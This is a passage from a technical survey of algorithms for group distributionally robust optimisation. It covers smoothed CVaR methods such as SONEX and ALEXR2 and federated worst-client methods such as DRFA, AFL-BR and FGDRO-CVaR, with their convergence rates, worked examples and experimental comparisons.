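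Chen and colleagues remove the kink by replacing f with its Moreau envelope. This differs from the use of the envelope in earlier proofs, where the algorithm never computes it. Here the function has one input and the envelope has a simple formula. With the smoothing parameter set to εK/N, it is

| Excess loss u | Smoothed hinge | Slope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| u ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 < u < ε | (N/K) u²/(2ε) | (N/K) u/ε |
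| u ≥ ε | (N/K)(u − ε/2) | N/K |

The slope now rises linearly from zero to N/K over an interval of length ε. The smoothed function is never above the hinge and is at most (N/K)ε/2 below it.

Suppose five groups have losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.63, 0.67 and 1.6, with K = 2 and ε = 0.1. The original CVaR objective gives the group at 0.63 no weight until its loss passes 0.67, when its weight jumps to 0.5. With the smoothed hinge, the best threshold is 0.60, and the groups at 0.63 and 0.67 get weights of 0.15 and 0.35. These weights change gradually as one loss overtakes the other.

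### The SONEX update, line by line

SONEX starts by estimating every group's loss from one batch per group. The proof takes these first batches to be large, of order ε⁻³ examples. Each later step has five parts:

1. Sample B₁ groups, and B₂ examples from each.
2. Update u_i for the sampled groups as in SONX, with averaging rate β and correction coefficient γ.
3. Compute G, the average over the sampled groups of the smoothed slope at u_i − s times ∇ℓ_i(w; z_i). As in SONX, this uses the u_i from before the update.
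4. Update the momentum, v ← (1 − α)v + αG, where α is between 0 and 1.
5. Update the model, w ← w − ηv, or take an Adam step.

The threshold s is an additional parameter, and the objective's derivative with respect to s is one minus the average smoothed slope. The theorem applies to a model picked at random from those produced during the run.

Chen and colleagues assume that Adam keeps the step sizes of all parameters between ηc_l and ηc_u. The number of steps then grows by a factor of (c_u/c_l)^2.5, which is about 316 if the largest step size is ten times the smallest. Adam does not guarantee that c_u/c_l stays small.

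### Where the ε⁻⁵ rate comes from

The SONEX theorem gives

T = O( N ε⁻⁵ / (B₁√B₂) )

SONEX requires smooth group losses, but SONX does not. With the values of α, β and η used in the proof, the gradient of the smoothed objective ends up with norm at most ε.

The squared sampling noise in v is of order α/min(B₁, B₂), so α must be of order min(B₁, B₂)ε². An error e in the loss estimate u_i changes the smoothed slope by up to order e/ε, because the slope rises from zero to N/K within a distance ε. To keep the resulting gradient error below ε, e must be of order ε², the same accuracy that SONX requires, so β is again of order B₂ε⁴.

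SONEX needs fewer steps than SONX because its smaller lag allows a larger step size η. In SONX, the model moves by η times a noisy gradient, whose size need not shrink as training converges. SONEX moves by η times v, and v shrinks to about ε as the model approaches a stationary point. Its lag is therefore of order Nηε/(B₁√β), and keeping this below ε² allows η to be of order B₁√B₂ ε³/N, one power of ε larger than in SONX. Each step lowers the smoothed objective by about ηε² or more until the gradient is small, so the number of steps is of order 1/(ηε²), which is the stated rate.

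With 30 groups, 8 groups per step, 32 examples per group and ε = 0.1, the formulas give about 660,000 steps for SONX and 66,000 for SONEX, ignoring constants. With 1,252 groups, 8 per step and 4 examples per group, they give 78 million steps for SONX and 7.8 million for SONEX. Sampling four times as many examples per group halves the steps but doubles the total number of examples.

Jiang and colleagues apply a similar correction to the gradient for smooth problems. Chen and colleagues found that doing so here would not improve their rate further, because the steepness of the smoothed slope, which is of order 1/ε, dominates the bound. Their rate remains ε⁻⁵, compared with the ε⁻⁴ baseline for ordinary nonconvex training.

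### From approximately to nearly stationary

The theorem applies to the smoothed objective. For the original CVaR objective, it guarantees only an approximate ε-stationary point. At such a point, one can change each group's loss by at most ε, keep the group gradients fixed, and find CVaR weights for the changed losses that give a weighted gradient of norm at most ε. This follows because the slope of the smoothed hinge at u is also a slope of the original hinge at some point within ε of u.

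The changed losses need not be the losses of any nearby model. For example, two groups might have losses 1 + 0.1x and 1 − 0.1x, with K = 1 and ε = 0.01. At x = 0.1 the losses are 1.01 and 0.99. Changing each by 0.01 makes them equal, and equal weights then cancel the two gradients, so x = 0.1 is approximately stationary. But it is not nearly 0.01-stationary, because the unchanged losses are equal only at x = 0, which is ten times further away than that definition allows, and the worst-group loss has a slope of size 0.1 everywhere else.

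Chen and colleagues close this gap with a condition on the Gram matrix of the group gradients, the N × N matrix of their pairwise inner products. Its smallest eigenvalue must be at least some fixed δ > 0 at every ε-stationary point of the smoothed objective, for all small enough ε. A small change in the parameters can then produce any combination of small changes in the N losses, so some nearby model has the changed losses.

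For CVaR, this condition makes sense only if s is treated as a parameter. At a stationary point the weighted group gradients cancel, so without s the matrix has a zero eigenvalue where the condition requires a positive one. Including s adds one to every entry of the matrix, so it no longer has to have a zero eigenvalue there.

The condition is still hard to satisfy. The smallest eigenvalue is at most half the squared distance between any two groups' gradients, so two groups with nearly identical data can make it very small. It is zero if two groups' gradients both vanish, which nearly happens when a large network trained without strong regularisation fits both groups almost perfectly.

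To check the condition, Chen and colleagues computed the smallest eigenvalue for models from the last training epoch. It was 0.021, 0.035 and 0.026 in three runs on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images with 30 groups, and 0.90 and 0.27 in two runs on CelebA with 16 groups. They did not report it for Amazon reviews, where near-duplicates are most likely because there are 1,252 groups. Positive values at the end of a few runs do not prove that there is a lower bound that holds for every smaller ε.

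The theorem applies only if ε is at most δ²/(16NC²L), where C bounds the slopes of the group losses and L bounds their smoothness. With C and L set to one, the lowest Camelyon17 value requires ε below about 9 × 10⁻⁷, and the rate formula then gives around 10³⁰ steps. The nearby stationary point may still be up to 4CNε/δ away, or about 5,800ε. These are worst-case constants and the true distance may be far smaller, but the theorem gives no practical assurance that a trained network is nearly stationary.

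If the reported eigenvalues leave out s, the CelebA model with an eigenvalue of 0.90 and 16 groups would not be close to stationary, because every weighted average of its group gradients would have norm at least √(0.90/16) ≈ 0.24.

### ALEXR2 and group losses with kinks

SONEX needs smooth group losses. Chen and colleagues also propose ALEXR2, which allows weakly convex losses by smoothing the hinge and then taking the Moreau envelope of the whole objective as a function of w. The gradient of this envelope depends on a proximal point that has no closed form, so an inner loop approximates it.

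The inner loop alternates between updating a candidate model and updating a multiplier for each sampled group, which acts like a group weight. It runs for order ε⁻³ steps. The outer loop then takes one momentum or Adam step towards the candidate, and order ε⁻² outer steps suffice. The total is again of order ε⁻⁵, up to logarithmic factors.

| | SONX | SONEX | ALEXR2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steps | N ε⁻⁶/(B₁√B₂) | N ε⁻⁵/(B₁√B₂) | N ε⁻⁵/(B₁B₂) + ε⁻⁵ |
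| Group losses | Weakly convex | Smooth | Weakly convex |
| Guaranteed point | Nearly stationary | Approximately stationary | Nearly stationary for the smoothed objective |
| Loops | One | One | Two |
| Model update | Plain gradient step | Momentum or Adam | Momentum or Adam |

ALEXR2 makes better use of large batches, because doubling B₂ halves the first term of its bound. It also drops the assumption that sampled losses have bounded slope on average. However, it needs smooth group losses, the eigenvalue condition and another run of the inner loop to reach a nearly stationary point of the original CVaR objective. Chen and colleagues tested ALEXR2 on classifiers with fairness constraints but not on group DRO.

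### Experiments with 16 to 1,252 groups

For group DRO, Chen and colleagues compared SONEX with SONX and with a version of Sagawa and colleagues' online algorithm extended to handle the CVaR cap on the weights. They started from pretrained networks, trained them on three datasets with K/N = 0.15, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

| Dataset | Task | Groups | K | Network | Sampled per step |
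| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camelyon17 | Detect tumours in tissue images | 30, by hospital and slide | 4.5 | DenseNet121 | 8 groups × 32 examples |
| Amazon | Classify the sentiment of reviews | 1,252, by reviewer | 187.8 | DistilBERT | 8 groups × 4 examples |
| CelebA | Recognise blond hair | 16, by four attributes | 2.4 | ResNet50 | 4 groups × 16 examples |

They found that SONEX performed better than both baselines. The evidence is a plot of training loss for each dataset and one plot of test accuracy.

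The comparison does not isolate the effect of smoothing, because SONEX used Adam while SONX used plain gradient steps, and Adam often trains networks such as DistilBERT much faster, whatever the objective. Running SONX with Adam would have separated the two effects, though no theorem covers that version. SONEX's ability to use Adam is still a practical advantage. In a separate experiment on a vision-language model, Chen and colleagues left SONX out because it failed to train the transformer.

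The settings also differ from those in the theorem. The proof requires a correction coefficient γ of at least N/B₁, which is about 4 for Camelyon17 and CelebA and 157 for Amazon, but the tuning range was only 0.01 to 0.2. The range for β was 0.1 to 0.8, whereas β shrinks as ε⁴ in the theory. The smoothing parameter was 0.01, 0.1 or 1. At K/N = 0.15, a value of 1 spreads the rise in slope over 6.7 units of loss, so most groups above the threshold would get weight in proportion to their excess loss, which makes the objective much softer than CVaR.

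Training-loss curves can show that one algorithm minimises the CVaR objective better than another in the same number of epochs, under the settings tested. But a lower training loss may not improve the worst group's test accuracy, as Sagawa and colleagues' CelebA results with standard training showed.

On Amazon, the CVaR loss averages over about 188 reviewers, so it can fall while the worst reviewer's loss rises. On Camelyon17, the standard test images come from a hospital absent from training, so the group DRO guarantee does not cover them. To show that each method helps the worst groups, one would need to compare its test accuracy on those groups with that of a well-tuned ERM model.

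### Rates published in 2026

Three papers from 2026 are relevant to whether ε⁻⁵ is still the best rate for this problem. Jiang and colleagues obtain a rate of ε⁻³, but their result requires a smooth outer function. For the nonsmooth case, they refer readers to Chen and colleagues.

Khan and Xu use explicit group weights and smooth the objective in a similar way. Their rate depends on an exponent θ between 0 and 1, which measures how quickly the gradient with respect to the weights vanishes as the weights approach the worst case. The sample complexity is ε⁻⁷ for θ = 1 and falls below ε⁻⁵ only if θ < 11/15. Group DRO generally needs θ = 1 because groups can tie. With two groups at equal weights and K = 1, the relevant gradient and the distance from the worst-case loss are both proportional to the difference between the two group losses, so they vanish at the same rate.

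*Stochastic Compositional Optimization via Hybrid Momentum Frank–Wolfe* (Chayti and Fakhouri, 2026) gives a bound with a smaller exponent. Its method replaces each group's loss with a linear approximation, finds the parameters that minimise the CVaR of these approximations, and moves part of the way towards them. The convergence measure is a gap, defined as how much that minimisation would lower the objective if the approximations were exact. For nonconvex losses, the expected gap after T steps is of order T^(−1/4), so reaching a gap of ε takes order ε⁻⁴ steps.

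A gap of ε is a weaker guarantee than a nearly ε-stationary point. In the example with losses 1 + 0.1x and 1 − 0.1x, where x is between −1 and 1, the gap at x = 0.1 is 0.01, yet that point is not nearly 0.01-stationary. In general, guaranteeing a nearly ε-stationary point requires a gap of order ε², which the bound guarantees after order ε⁻⁸ steps.

The method also suits small models better than deep networks. The parameters must stay in a bounded convex set, every step samples all the groups, and the algorithm stores a running gradient for each group. Storing these gradients for DistilBERT, which has about 66 million parameters, and the 1,252 Amazon groups would require some 83 billion numbers. Chayti and Fakhouri tested the method on predicting film ratings by matrix completion, with both worst-group and CVaR objectives.

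## Protecting the single worst client with DRFA and AFL-BR

SONX and SONEX need direct access to every group's data, which federated learning does not allow. DRFA and AFL-BR treat each client as a group and minimise the worst client's loss, which is the CVaR objective with K = 1.

### Agnostic federated learning

Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, questioned FedAvg's objective, which weights clients by how much data they contribute. For phones, that depends partly on whose devices are charging and online, and the users of the finished model may be a quite different mix. Mohri et al. therefore proposed minimising the loss on the worst mixture of clients, which is group DRO with clients as groups.

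To show that the choice of target matters even with unlimited data, they constructed an example with one input and two clients that have equal amounts of data. Client 1's labels are always class 1, and client 2's labels are class 0 or class 1 with equal probability. The model outputs one number, the probability it assigns to class 1. The last row of the table, which is not in their paper, shows the result of minimising the larger of the two excess losses.

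| What training minimises | Probability for class 1 | Loss on client 1 | Loss on client 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average loss | 0.75 | 0.288 | 0.837 |
| Worst-client loss | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Worst excess loss | 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.916 |

Ordinary training gives a worst-client loss 0.144 above the minimum, and more data would not close the gap. But the example is also a good argument against the worst-client objective. Client 2's labels are coin flips, so no model can get its loss below 0.693. To reach that value, the agnostic model more than doubles the loss on client 1, whose labels are perfectly predictable. Judged by excess loss, ordinary training is much closer to the best compromise. Oren and colleagues found the same problem with news and restaurant reviews.

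Mohri and colleagues also bounded how far the loss on new data can exceed the training loss. Suppose that losses lie between 0 and M, that client i has n_i training examples, and that Λ is a finite set of client weightings. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model and every p in Λ satisfy

loss on the mixture ≤ training loss on the mixture + complexity term + M √( ½ log(|Λ|/δ) Σ p_i²/n_i )

The complexity term measures how easily the class of models can fit random noise. The sum Σ p_i²/n_i is smallest when the weights match the clients' shares of the data. If all the weight is on client i, the sum is 1/n_i, so the other clients' data do not tighten the bound. For the worst-client loss, Λ needs to contain only the N weightings that put all the weight on a single client.

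With 100 clients, M = 1 and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.02 for a client with 10,000 examples and 0.11 for one with 300. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) notes that the bound is loose for phones, which typically hold only a few hundred examples. Mohri and colleagues suggest merging clients into larger clusters when there are many, and penalising weights that are far from the clients' shares of the data.

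The algorithm that later papers call AFL takes a gradient step for the model and another for the weights, then projects the weights back onto the simplex. For convex losses, its error falls as 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. Every step requires an exchange with the server, and DRFA is designed to reduce the number of these exchanges.

### How DRFA updates the weights between rounds

Deng, Kamani and Mahdavi (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging*, combined the worst-client objective with FedAvg's local steps. In DRFA, each client takes H local steps per communication round, and the weights p stay fixed during those steps. A round works as follows:

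1. The server draws b clients at random, with probabilities equal to their weights p_i. It also picks a random step number t′ between 1 and H, and sends the drawn clients t′ and the current model.
2. Each of these clients takes H SGD steps on its own data and keeps a copy of its model as it stood after step t′.
3. The clients send back both models. The server averages the final models to get the next global model, and averages the copies to get a snapshot.
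4. The server draws another b clients, this time uniformly, and sends them the snapshot. Each returns its loss on a small batch.
5. The server forms a vector v with N/b times the loss for each client that replied and zero for the rest. It replaces p by the projection of p + γHv onto the simplex, where γ is a step size.

The average in step 3 is unweighted because the sampling in step 1 has already applied the weights.

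DRFA uses the snapshot to estimate a sum of losses without computing each one. A method that synchronised after every step would add up each client's loss under all H intermediate averaged models. Suppose H = 10 and a client's loss under these models falls evenly from 1.0 to 0.1, so the correct sum is 5.5. DRFA estimates it as ten times the loss at one random step, which averages 5.5. Using the final model every time would give 1.0. However, a single DRFA estimate can be anything from 1 to 10, and its variance grows as H².

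Step 4 samples clients uniformly so that a client with zero weight can regain weight. Such a client never takes part in step 1, so if the server collected losses only from the step 1 clients, it would not detect that this client had become the worst. However, this separate sample requires a second exchange in every round.

Deng and colleagues also propose DRFA-Prox, a variant that allows a penalty on the weights, such as the KL divergence, and has the same proven convergence rates.

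### Why local steps do not reduce the proven number of rounds

Deng and colleagues assume smooth losses, bounded gradients, noise with bounded variance and a bounded set of parameters. For convex losses, they prove that after T local steps, every client's expected loss is at most order T^(−3/8) above the lowest possible worst-client loss. With H of order T^(1/4) local steps per round, this takes order T^(3/4) rounds, whereas AFL takes T.

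DRFA and AFL need the same order of communication rounds to reach an error of ε, but DRFA needs more computation. AFL needs ε⁻² steps, with one round for each. DRFA makes less progress per step and needs ε^(−8/3) steps, but T steps take only on the order of T^(3/4) rounds, which gives ε⁻² rounds.

For nonconvex losses the comparison is worse. Deng and colleagues bound the average squared gradient of the Moreau envelope by order T^(−1/8), again with T^(3/4) rounds. The usual measure is the gradient's norm and not its square, so the rate for comparison with other methods is T^(−1/16). Setting T^(−1/16) = ε gives T = ε⁻¹⁶ local steps and (ε⁻¹⁶)^(3/4) = ε⁻¹² rounds. Bai and colleagues work out what the same analysis gives when H = 1, so that clients synchronise after every step:

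| DRFA, nonconvex losses | Gradient norm after T steps | Local steps to reach ε | Rounds to reach ε |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H = T^(1/4) | T^(−1/16) | ε⁻¹⁶ | ε⁻¹² |
| H = 1 | T^(−1/8) | ε⁻⁸ | ε⁻⁸ |

At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and the number of clients, local steps raise the bound from 10⁸ to 10¹² rounds. They reduce the number of rounds per update, but not the number needed to reach a given accuracy.

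Part of this loss comes from the choice of step size. Bai and colleagues restate the bound with the model's step size η left open. With R as the number of rounds, its two main terms for the model are 1/(ηT), which is large if the model moves too slowly, and ηH√R, which is large if the model moves too far for the weights to adjust. Deng and colleagues set η proportional to T^(−3/4), which makes these terms T^(−1/4) and T^(−1/8). With η proportional to T^(−13/16), both would be T^(−3/16), and the number of rounds would fall to ε⁻⁸. Even then, local steps would only match the method that synchronises at every step.

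Local steps fare better in experiments. Deng and colleagues trained a logistic regression on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images in ten classes, with ten clients that each held a single class. With H = 10, DRFA reached 50% accuracy on the worst client in fewer rounds than AFL, but AFL needed fewer local steps. FedAvg had not reached 50% on the worst client after 300 rounds. Over the first 100 rounds, DRFA's average accuracy was as good as FedAvg's.

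Too many local steps can still hurt, because each client's model moves towards the optimum for its own data. Krouka, Ben Issaid and Bennis (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Client Drift Minimization*, add a correction for this client drift to DRFA's local updates. It subtracts a stored estimate of the client's own gradient and pulls the local model back towards the global one. Their method had higher worst-client accuracy than DRFA on Kuzushiji-MNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. They also measured how many rounds it took to reach 85% accuracy on the worst client:

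| Local steps per round | Rounds | Local steps in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 48 | 240 |
| 10 | 41 | 410 |
| 20 | 32 | 640 |
| 30 | 25 | 750 |

Taking six times as many local steps per round roughly halved the number of rounds and tripled the computation. This is worthwhile when communication is the bottleneck, but the theory does not predict it. The convex guarantee of Krouka and colleagues is still of order T^(−3/8) with T^(3/4) rounds.

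### AFL-BR and its restarts

Bai and colleagues found that these bounds also hide a strong dependence on the number of clients N. Deng and colleagues treat the N client losses as a single vector and measure changes in it by Euclidean length. If every loss changes by 0.1, this vector moves by 0.1√N, which is 1.0 for 100 clients and 3.2 for 1,000. With such terms written out, synchronised DRFA needs on the order of N²ε⁻⁸ rounds, and the stochastic gradient descent ascent method of Lin and colleagues needs N^(7/2)ε⁻⁸.

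AFL-BR reduces the dependence on N to a logarithm. It uses no local steps. In each round:

1. Every client draws an example and sends the server its loss and gradient under the current model.
2. The server sends back the weighted gradient Σ p_i g_i, where g_i is client i's gradient, and every client takes the same model step, w ← w − η_w Σ p_i g_i.
3. The server multiplies each p_i by exp(η_p × client i's loss) and divides the weights by their sum.
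4. After every B rounds, where B is √T rounded up, the server skips step 3 and resets all the weights to 1/N.

Apart from the restarts in step 4, this algorithm is close to Sagawa and colleagues' online algorithm with every group sampled at every step. Step 3 is called mirror ascent because it is a gradient ascent step that measures distance by KL divergence instead of Euclidean length.

The proof has to control the dual gap, which is the worst-client loss minus the weighted loss Σ p_i ℓ_i(w) under the current weights. Each model step lowers the weighted loss, which helps reduce the worst-client loss only if this gap is small. Exponential weights would close the gap by themselves on a fixed model, but the worst client can change as the model changes.

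Bai and colleagues deal with this by looking at one block of B rounds at a time. Let j be the worst client at the start of the block, when the model is w_s, and let k be the worst client at a later round t in the same block. The gap at round t splits into two parts:

[ℓ_k(w_t) − ℓ_j(w_t)] + [ℓ_j(w_t) − Σ p_i ℓ_i(w_t)]

The first bracket is the cost of continuing to compare with client j after client k has overtaken it. At the start of the block, k's loss was no higher than j's, so

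ℓ_k(w_t) − ℓ_j(w_t) ≤ [ℓ_k(w_t) − ℓ_k(w_s)] + [ℓ_j(w_s) − ℓ_j(w_t)] ≤ 2G ‖w_t − w_s‖

where G bounds the slope of every client's loss. This part is small if the model has not moved far since the block began.

The second bracket, summed over the block, is the regret of the weights against a fixed client. For exponential weights, the average regret per round is at most of order D/(η_p B) + η_p σ². Here D is the KL divergence from the weights at the start of the block to the weighting that puts all the weight on client j, and σ measures the noise in the sampled losses. If the block starts from equal weights, D = log N.

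The restarts keep D small. In the earlier example with five groups, suppose the model stays fixed for 1,000 updates with η_p = 0.01. The group with loss 0.2 then has a weight of less than one in a million. If it then became the worst group, D would be about 14, whereas log 5 is 1.6. Longer runs could make D grow without limit. A restart discards the information accumulated in the weights, but the proof shows that this does little harm when restarts happen only once every √T rounds.

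### The AFL-BR guarantee

Theorem 1 assumes that each client's loss is L-smooth with gradients of norm at most G, and that the worst-client loss is bounded below. Sampled gradients must have bounded variance, and the noise in sampled losses must have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's with standard deviation σ. The losses themselves can be arbitrarily large, which earlier analyses did not allow. Write F for the worst-client loss, Γ² for the bound on the mean squared norm of the sampled gradients, and Δ for the height of the Moreau envelope at the start above the lower bound on F. With η_w = 1/(8LT^(3/4)) and η_p = 2√(log N)/(σT^(1/4)), a model picked at random from the run satisfies

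E‖∇F_μ(w)‖² ≤ [32LΔ + 4GΓ + 16Lσ√(log N)] / T^(1/4) + 10Γ²/T^(1/2) + Γ²/(2T^(3/4))

where μ = 1/(2L). The term with GΓ comes from the model's movement within a block, and the term with √(log N) comes from the regret. The restarts contribute 10Γ²/T^(1/2), which is negligible for large T.

Taking the square root gives a rate of (log N)^(1/4) T^(−1/8), so AFL-BR reaches ε in order (log N)² ε⁻⁸ rounds. The last column below gives the factor by which each bound grows when N rises from 20 to 1,000 at a fixed ε:

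| Method | Rounds to reach ε | Growth from 20 to 1,000 clients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient descent ascent | N^(7/2) ε⁻⁸ | 880,000 |
| DRFA, H = T^(1/4) | ε⁻¹² + N² ε⁻⁸ | Up to 2,500 |
| DRFA, H = 1 | N² ε⁻⁸ | 2,500 |
| AFL-BR | (log N)² ε⁻⁸ | 5.3 |

This greatly improves the dependence on N but not on ε. With L, Δ, G, σ and the gradient variance all set to one, N = 100 and ε = 0.1, the theorem's bound is about 3 × 10¹⁵ rounds. That is too many to run, so the bound is useful for comparing how methods scale but not for planning a training run.

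Bai and colleagues mention two faster rates from earlier work on the same objective. Methods with nested inner loops achieve T^(−1/6), or ε⁻⁶ steps. The rate can reach T^(−1/4), or ε⁻⁴ steps, if the model stays in a bounded region and strict complementarity holds, meaning that every client tied for the highest loss has a positive weight at the solution. Guo and Yang's FGDRO-CVaR also covers the worst-client loss when K = 1.

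AFL-BR can run on a single machine as well, and its guarantee then covers group DRO with exponential weights and nonconvex losses.

### Compressing the messages

In every AFL-BR round, each client sends a full gradient and receives another. AFL-COM, from the same paper, compresses the gradients in both directions. The sender keeps only the k entries of largest magnitude (Top-k) or k random entries (Rand-k). It stores the entries it left out and adds them to its next message, a technique called error feedback.

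The changing weights make error feedback harder. Suppose compression drops 0.3 from one entry of a client's gradient in a round when the client's weight is 0.01, so the server's update is missing 0.003. If the client sends the 0.3 in a later round, when its weight is 0.5, the server adds 0.15 instead of 0.003. To prevent this, clients in AFL-COM multiply their gradients by their weights before compressing them, so each stored remainder is already scaled by the weight from its own round.

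With Rand-k, the server and all the clients can generate the same random choice of entries from a shared seed. The clients then need not send the positions of the entries, and the server's own compression adds no further error, because the sum it receives is already zero outside those entries. For suitable k, the total communication needed to reach ε falls by a factor of order (log N)^(1/4) with Top-k and (log N)^(1/2) with Rand-k. Ignoring constants, these factors are only 1.6 and 2.6 for 1,000 clients. The reductions were much larger in experiments, where Rand-k with 10% of the entries had about the same worst-client accuracy as AFL-BR for the same number of rounds.

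### Experiments with 10 to 1,000 clients

Bai and colleagues used FEMNIST to test how the number of training rounds needed depends on the number of clients, N. FEMNIST is a set of handwritten characters in 62 classes, and each client is one writer. They took the 20, 50, 100, 500 or 1,000 writers with the most data and trained a small convolutional network, with every client taking part in every round. DRFA used three local steps per round. For each N, they counted the rounds each method needed to reach a target accuracy on its worst client and averaged the counts over five runs.

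AFL-BR and DRFA needed a similar number of rounds with 20 and 50 clients. From 100 clients upwards, AFL-BR needed fewer rounds than both DRFA and gradient descent ascent. This fits the theory, but the target accuracy fell from 72% at 20 clients to 70% at 100 and 46% at 1,000. The experiment therefore compares methods at each N and does not measure how the number of rounds needed to reach a fixed accuracy grows with N. DRFA might also have done better with more than three local steps, given what Krouka and colleagues found.

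They ran a second comparison with ten clients on Fashion-MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Each client held 80% of the images of one class and an equal share of the remaining 20% of every other class. To reach a given worst-client accuracy, AFL-BR needed fewer rounds than AFL, and about as many as DRFA or fewer. DRFA also needed fewer rounds than AFL, as it had in Deng and colleagues' own experiments, although its proven bound on rounds is worse than its fully synchronised version's. The bounds are upper limits for the hardest problems, and on these datasets three local steps evidently make more progress than one.

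### Uncertainty inside each client

All of these methods treat a client's training examples as if they described its data exactly. Mohri and colleagues' bound shows how risky this is for a client with 300 examples. To address this on a single machine, Konti, Shen and colleagues surrounded each group's distribution with a ball of nearby ones. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to federated learning with a method called BiDRO-FedAvg.

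They measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance, which is based on how far one has to move probability to turn one distribution into another. Client i's ball contains every distribution within distance r_i of its training data, and clients with less data can have a larger r_i. The ambiguity set contains every mixture, with any weights, of one distribution from each ball. The worst case over this set separates by client:

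min over w of [ max over p in Δ of Σ p_i × (worst expected loss in client i's ball) ]

This is the worst-client problem again, with each client's loss replaced by a more pessimistic one.

If every client's true distribution lies inside its ball, every mixture of the true distributions lies in the ambiguity set. The robust objective is then an upper bound on the model's expected loss at deployment, whatever the mix of clients. If each ball contains its client's true distribution with probability 99%, independently of the others, the probability that they all do is 94% for six clients but only 37% for 100. Liu and colleagues give a second bound for clients that resemble each other. If the true distributions are all within distance δ of each other, one accurate client with a ball larger than δ is enough to cover every client's true distribution, and extra clients make it more likely that there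 is such a client.

The robust value can also be too pessimistic. When all the balls contain the true distribution, the robust value exceeds the true loss by at most C(2r + δ), where r is the largest radius and C bounds how fast the loss changes with the data. More data per client allows a smaller r but does not reduce δ.

The weak point is how large the balls must be. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Multi-Source Data* (2026), an earlier version of the work, gives a radius that shrinks as n_i^(−1/d) for data with d dimensions, when d is large enough. With d = 5, halving the radius takes 32 times as much data. For images with hundreds of pixels, no realistic amount of data would shrink it noticeably, so practitioners have to choose the radius by other means.

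BiDRO-FedAvg replaces the balls with a penalty on moving the data. Before each local step, the client draws an example z and looks for a nearby z′ that maximises

ℓ(w; z′) − ρ_i × (cost of moving z to z′)

It then takes its gradient step on z′. A smaller ρ_i allows larger changes, as a larger ball would. The rest of the algorithm follows DRFA, including the sampling by weight and the random snapshot. The penalty corresponds to a ball whose radius changes with the model. The coverage guarantee is for the problem with fixed balls, so it does not automatically apply to the model that the algorithm trains.

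The convergence proof covers only convex losses and requires ρ_i to be large enough that the search for z′ has a single solution. With H of order T^(1/8), the error is of order T^(−3/8) plus a term for solving that search inexactly. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes about ε^(−7/3) rounds, slightly more than DRFA's ε⁻².

Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated demand data from six markets, using a linear model. The first market supplied 60% of the training data and the sixth only 2.5%, or 25 examples. At deployment these shares were reversed, and the data within most markets shifted too. The table gives the mean squared error at deployment, averaged over ten repetitions. DRO-FL, an earlier method, also allows for uncertainty within clients but uses the same radius for all of them.

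| Method | All clients synchronise after every step | Same number of rounds, each method's own schedule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FedAvg | 0.0352 | 0.0321 |
| AFL | 0.0148 | 0.0157 |
| DRFA | 0.0148 | 0.0146 |
| DRO-FL | 0.0142 | 0.0150 |
| BiDRO-FedAvg | 0.0136 | 0.0133 |

Most of the improvement over FedAvg comes from guarding against the worst mix of clients, which AFL and DRFA already do. The balls add a further gain of about 0.001, smaller than the standard deviation of 0.002 to 0.003 across repetitions. All the methods used the same ten datasets, so a consistent difference could still be real, but the paper reports no test of this. When the deployment shares matched the training shares, FedAvg had the lowest error, even though the data within the markets had shifted.

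## Averaging the worst clients with FGDRO-CVaR

A single client with mislabelled or unusually hard data can dominate training on the worst-client loss. FGDRO-CVaR, from Guo and Yang, instead minimises the average loss of the K worst clients, so no client's weight exceeds 1/K. It also replaces the weights that DRFA and AFL-BR keep on the server with the threshold s from the CVaR formula. Each client holds a copy of s and updates it between communication rounds.

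*Federated Learning with Superquantile Aggregation for Heterogeneous Data* (2021) had already used CVaR over clients in federated learning, under its other name, the superquantile, and analysed convergence for both convex and nonconvex losses. Guo and Yang add an algorithm that trains s alongside the model.

### The algorithm

The objective is the threshold form of CVaR multiplied by K/N:

F(w, s) = (K/N) s + (1/N) Σ (ℓ_i(w) − s)_+

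Client i stores a local model w_i, a local threshold s_i and a moving-average estimate u_i of its own loss. At the start of a round it replaces w_i and s_i with the server's averages but keeps u_i. It then takes I local steps:

1. Draw a small batch z and set u_i ← (1 − β)u_i + βℓ(w_i; z).
2. If u_i exceeds s_i, the client is active. It takes an SGD step on w_i and raises s_i by η(1 − K/N).
3. Otherwise it leaves w_i alone and lowers s_i by ηK/N.

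The server then averages the local models and the local thresholds, weighting every client equally. The average threshold rises if clients were active in more than K/N of all their steps, and falls if they were active in fewer. An inactive client needs no gradient, so its steps take little computation, but they still improve its loss estimate.

### One round with three clients

Suppose the model is a single number w, K = 1, and clients A, B and C have losses (w − 0.5)², (w − 1)² and (w + 1.2)². The round starts at w = 0 and s = 1.05, with accurate loss estimates of 0.25, 1.00 and 1.44. There is no sampling noise, β is 0.5, and each client takes three local steps. The step size is 0.1 for the model and 0.3 for the threshold, so each local step raises a client's threshold by 0.2 or lowers it by 0.1.

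| Client | Step | Estimate u | Threshold before | Active | Threshold after | Model after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0.25 | 1.05 | No | 0.95 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 0.25 | 0.95 | No | 0.85 | 0 |
| A | 3 | 0.25 | 0.85 | No | 0.75 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1.00 | 1.05 | No | 0.95 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1.00 | 0.95 | Yes | 1.15 | 0.20 |
| B | 3 | 0.82 | 1.15 | No | 1.05 | 0.20 |
| C | 1 | 1.44 | 1.05 | Yes | 1.25 | −0.24 |
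| C | 2 | 1.18 | 1.25 | No | 1.15 | −0.24 |
| C | 3 | 1.05 | 1.15 | No | 1.05 | −0.24 |

The server's new averages are w = −0.013 and s = 0.95, and the worst-client loss has fallen from 1.44 to 1.41. C's stored estimate is now 1.05 because it followed C's local model, but C's loss on the averaged model is 1.41. The convergence proof has to bound this error.

### What the threshold does that server-side weights cannot

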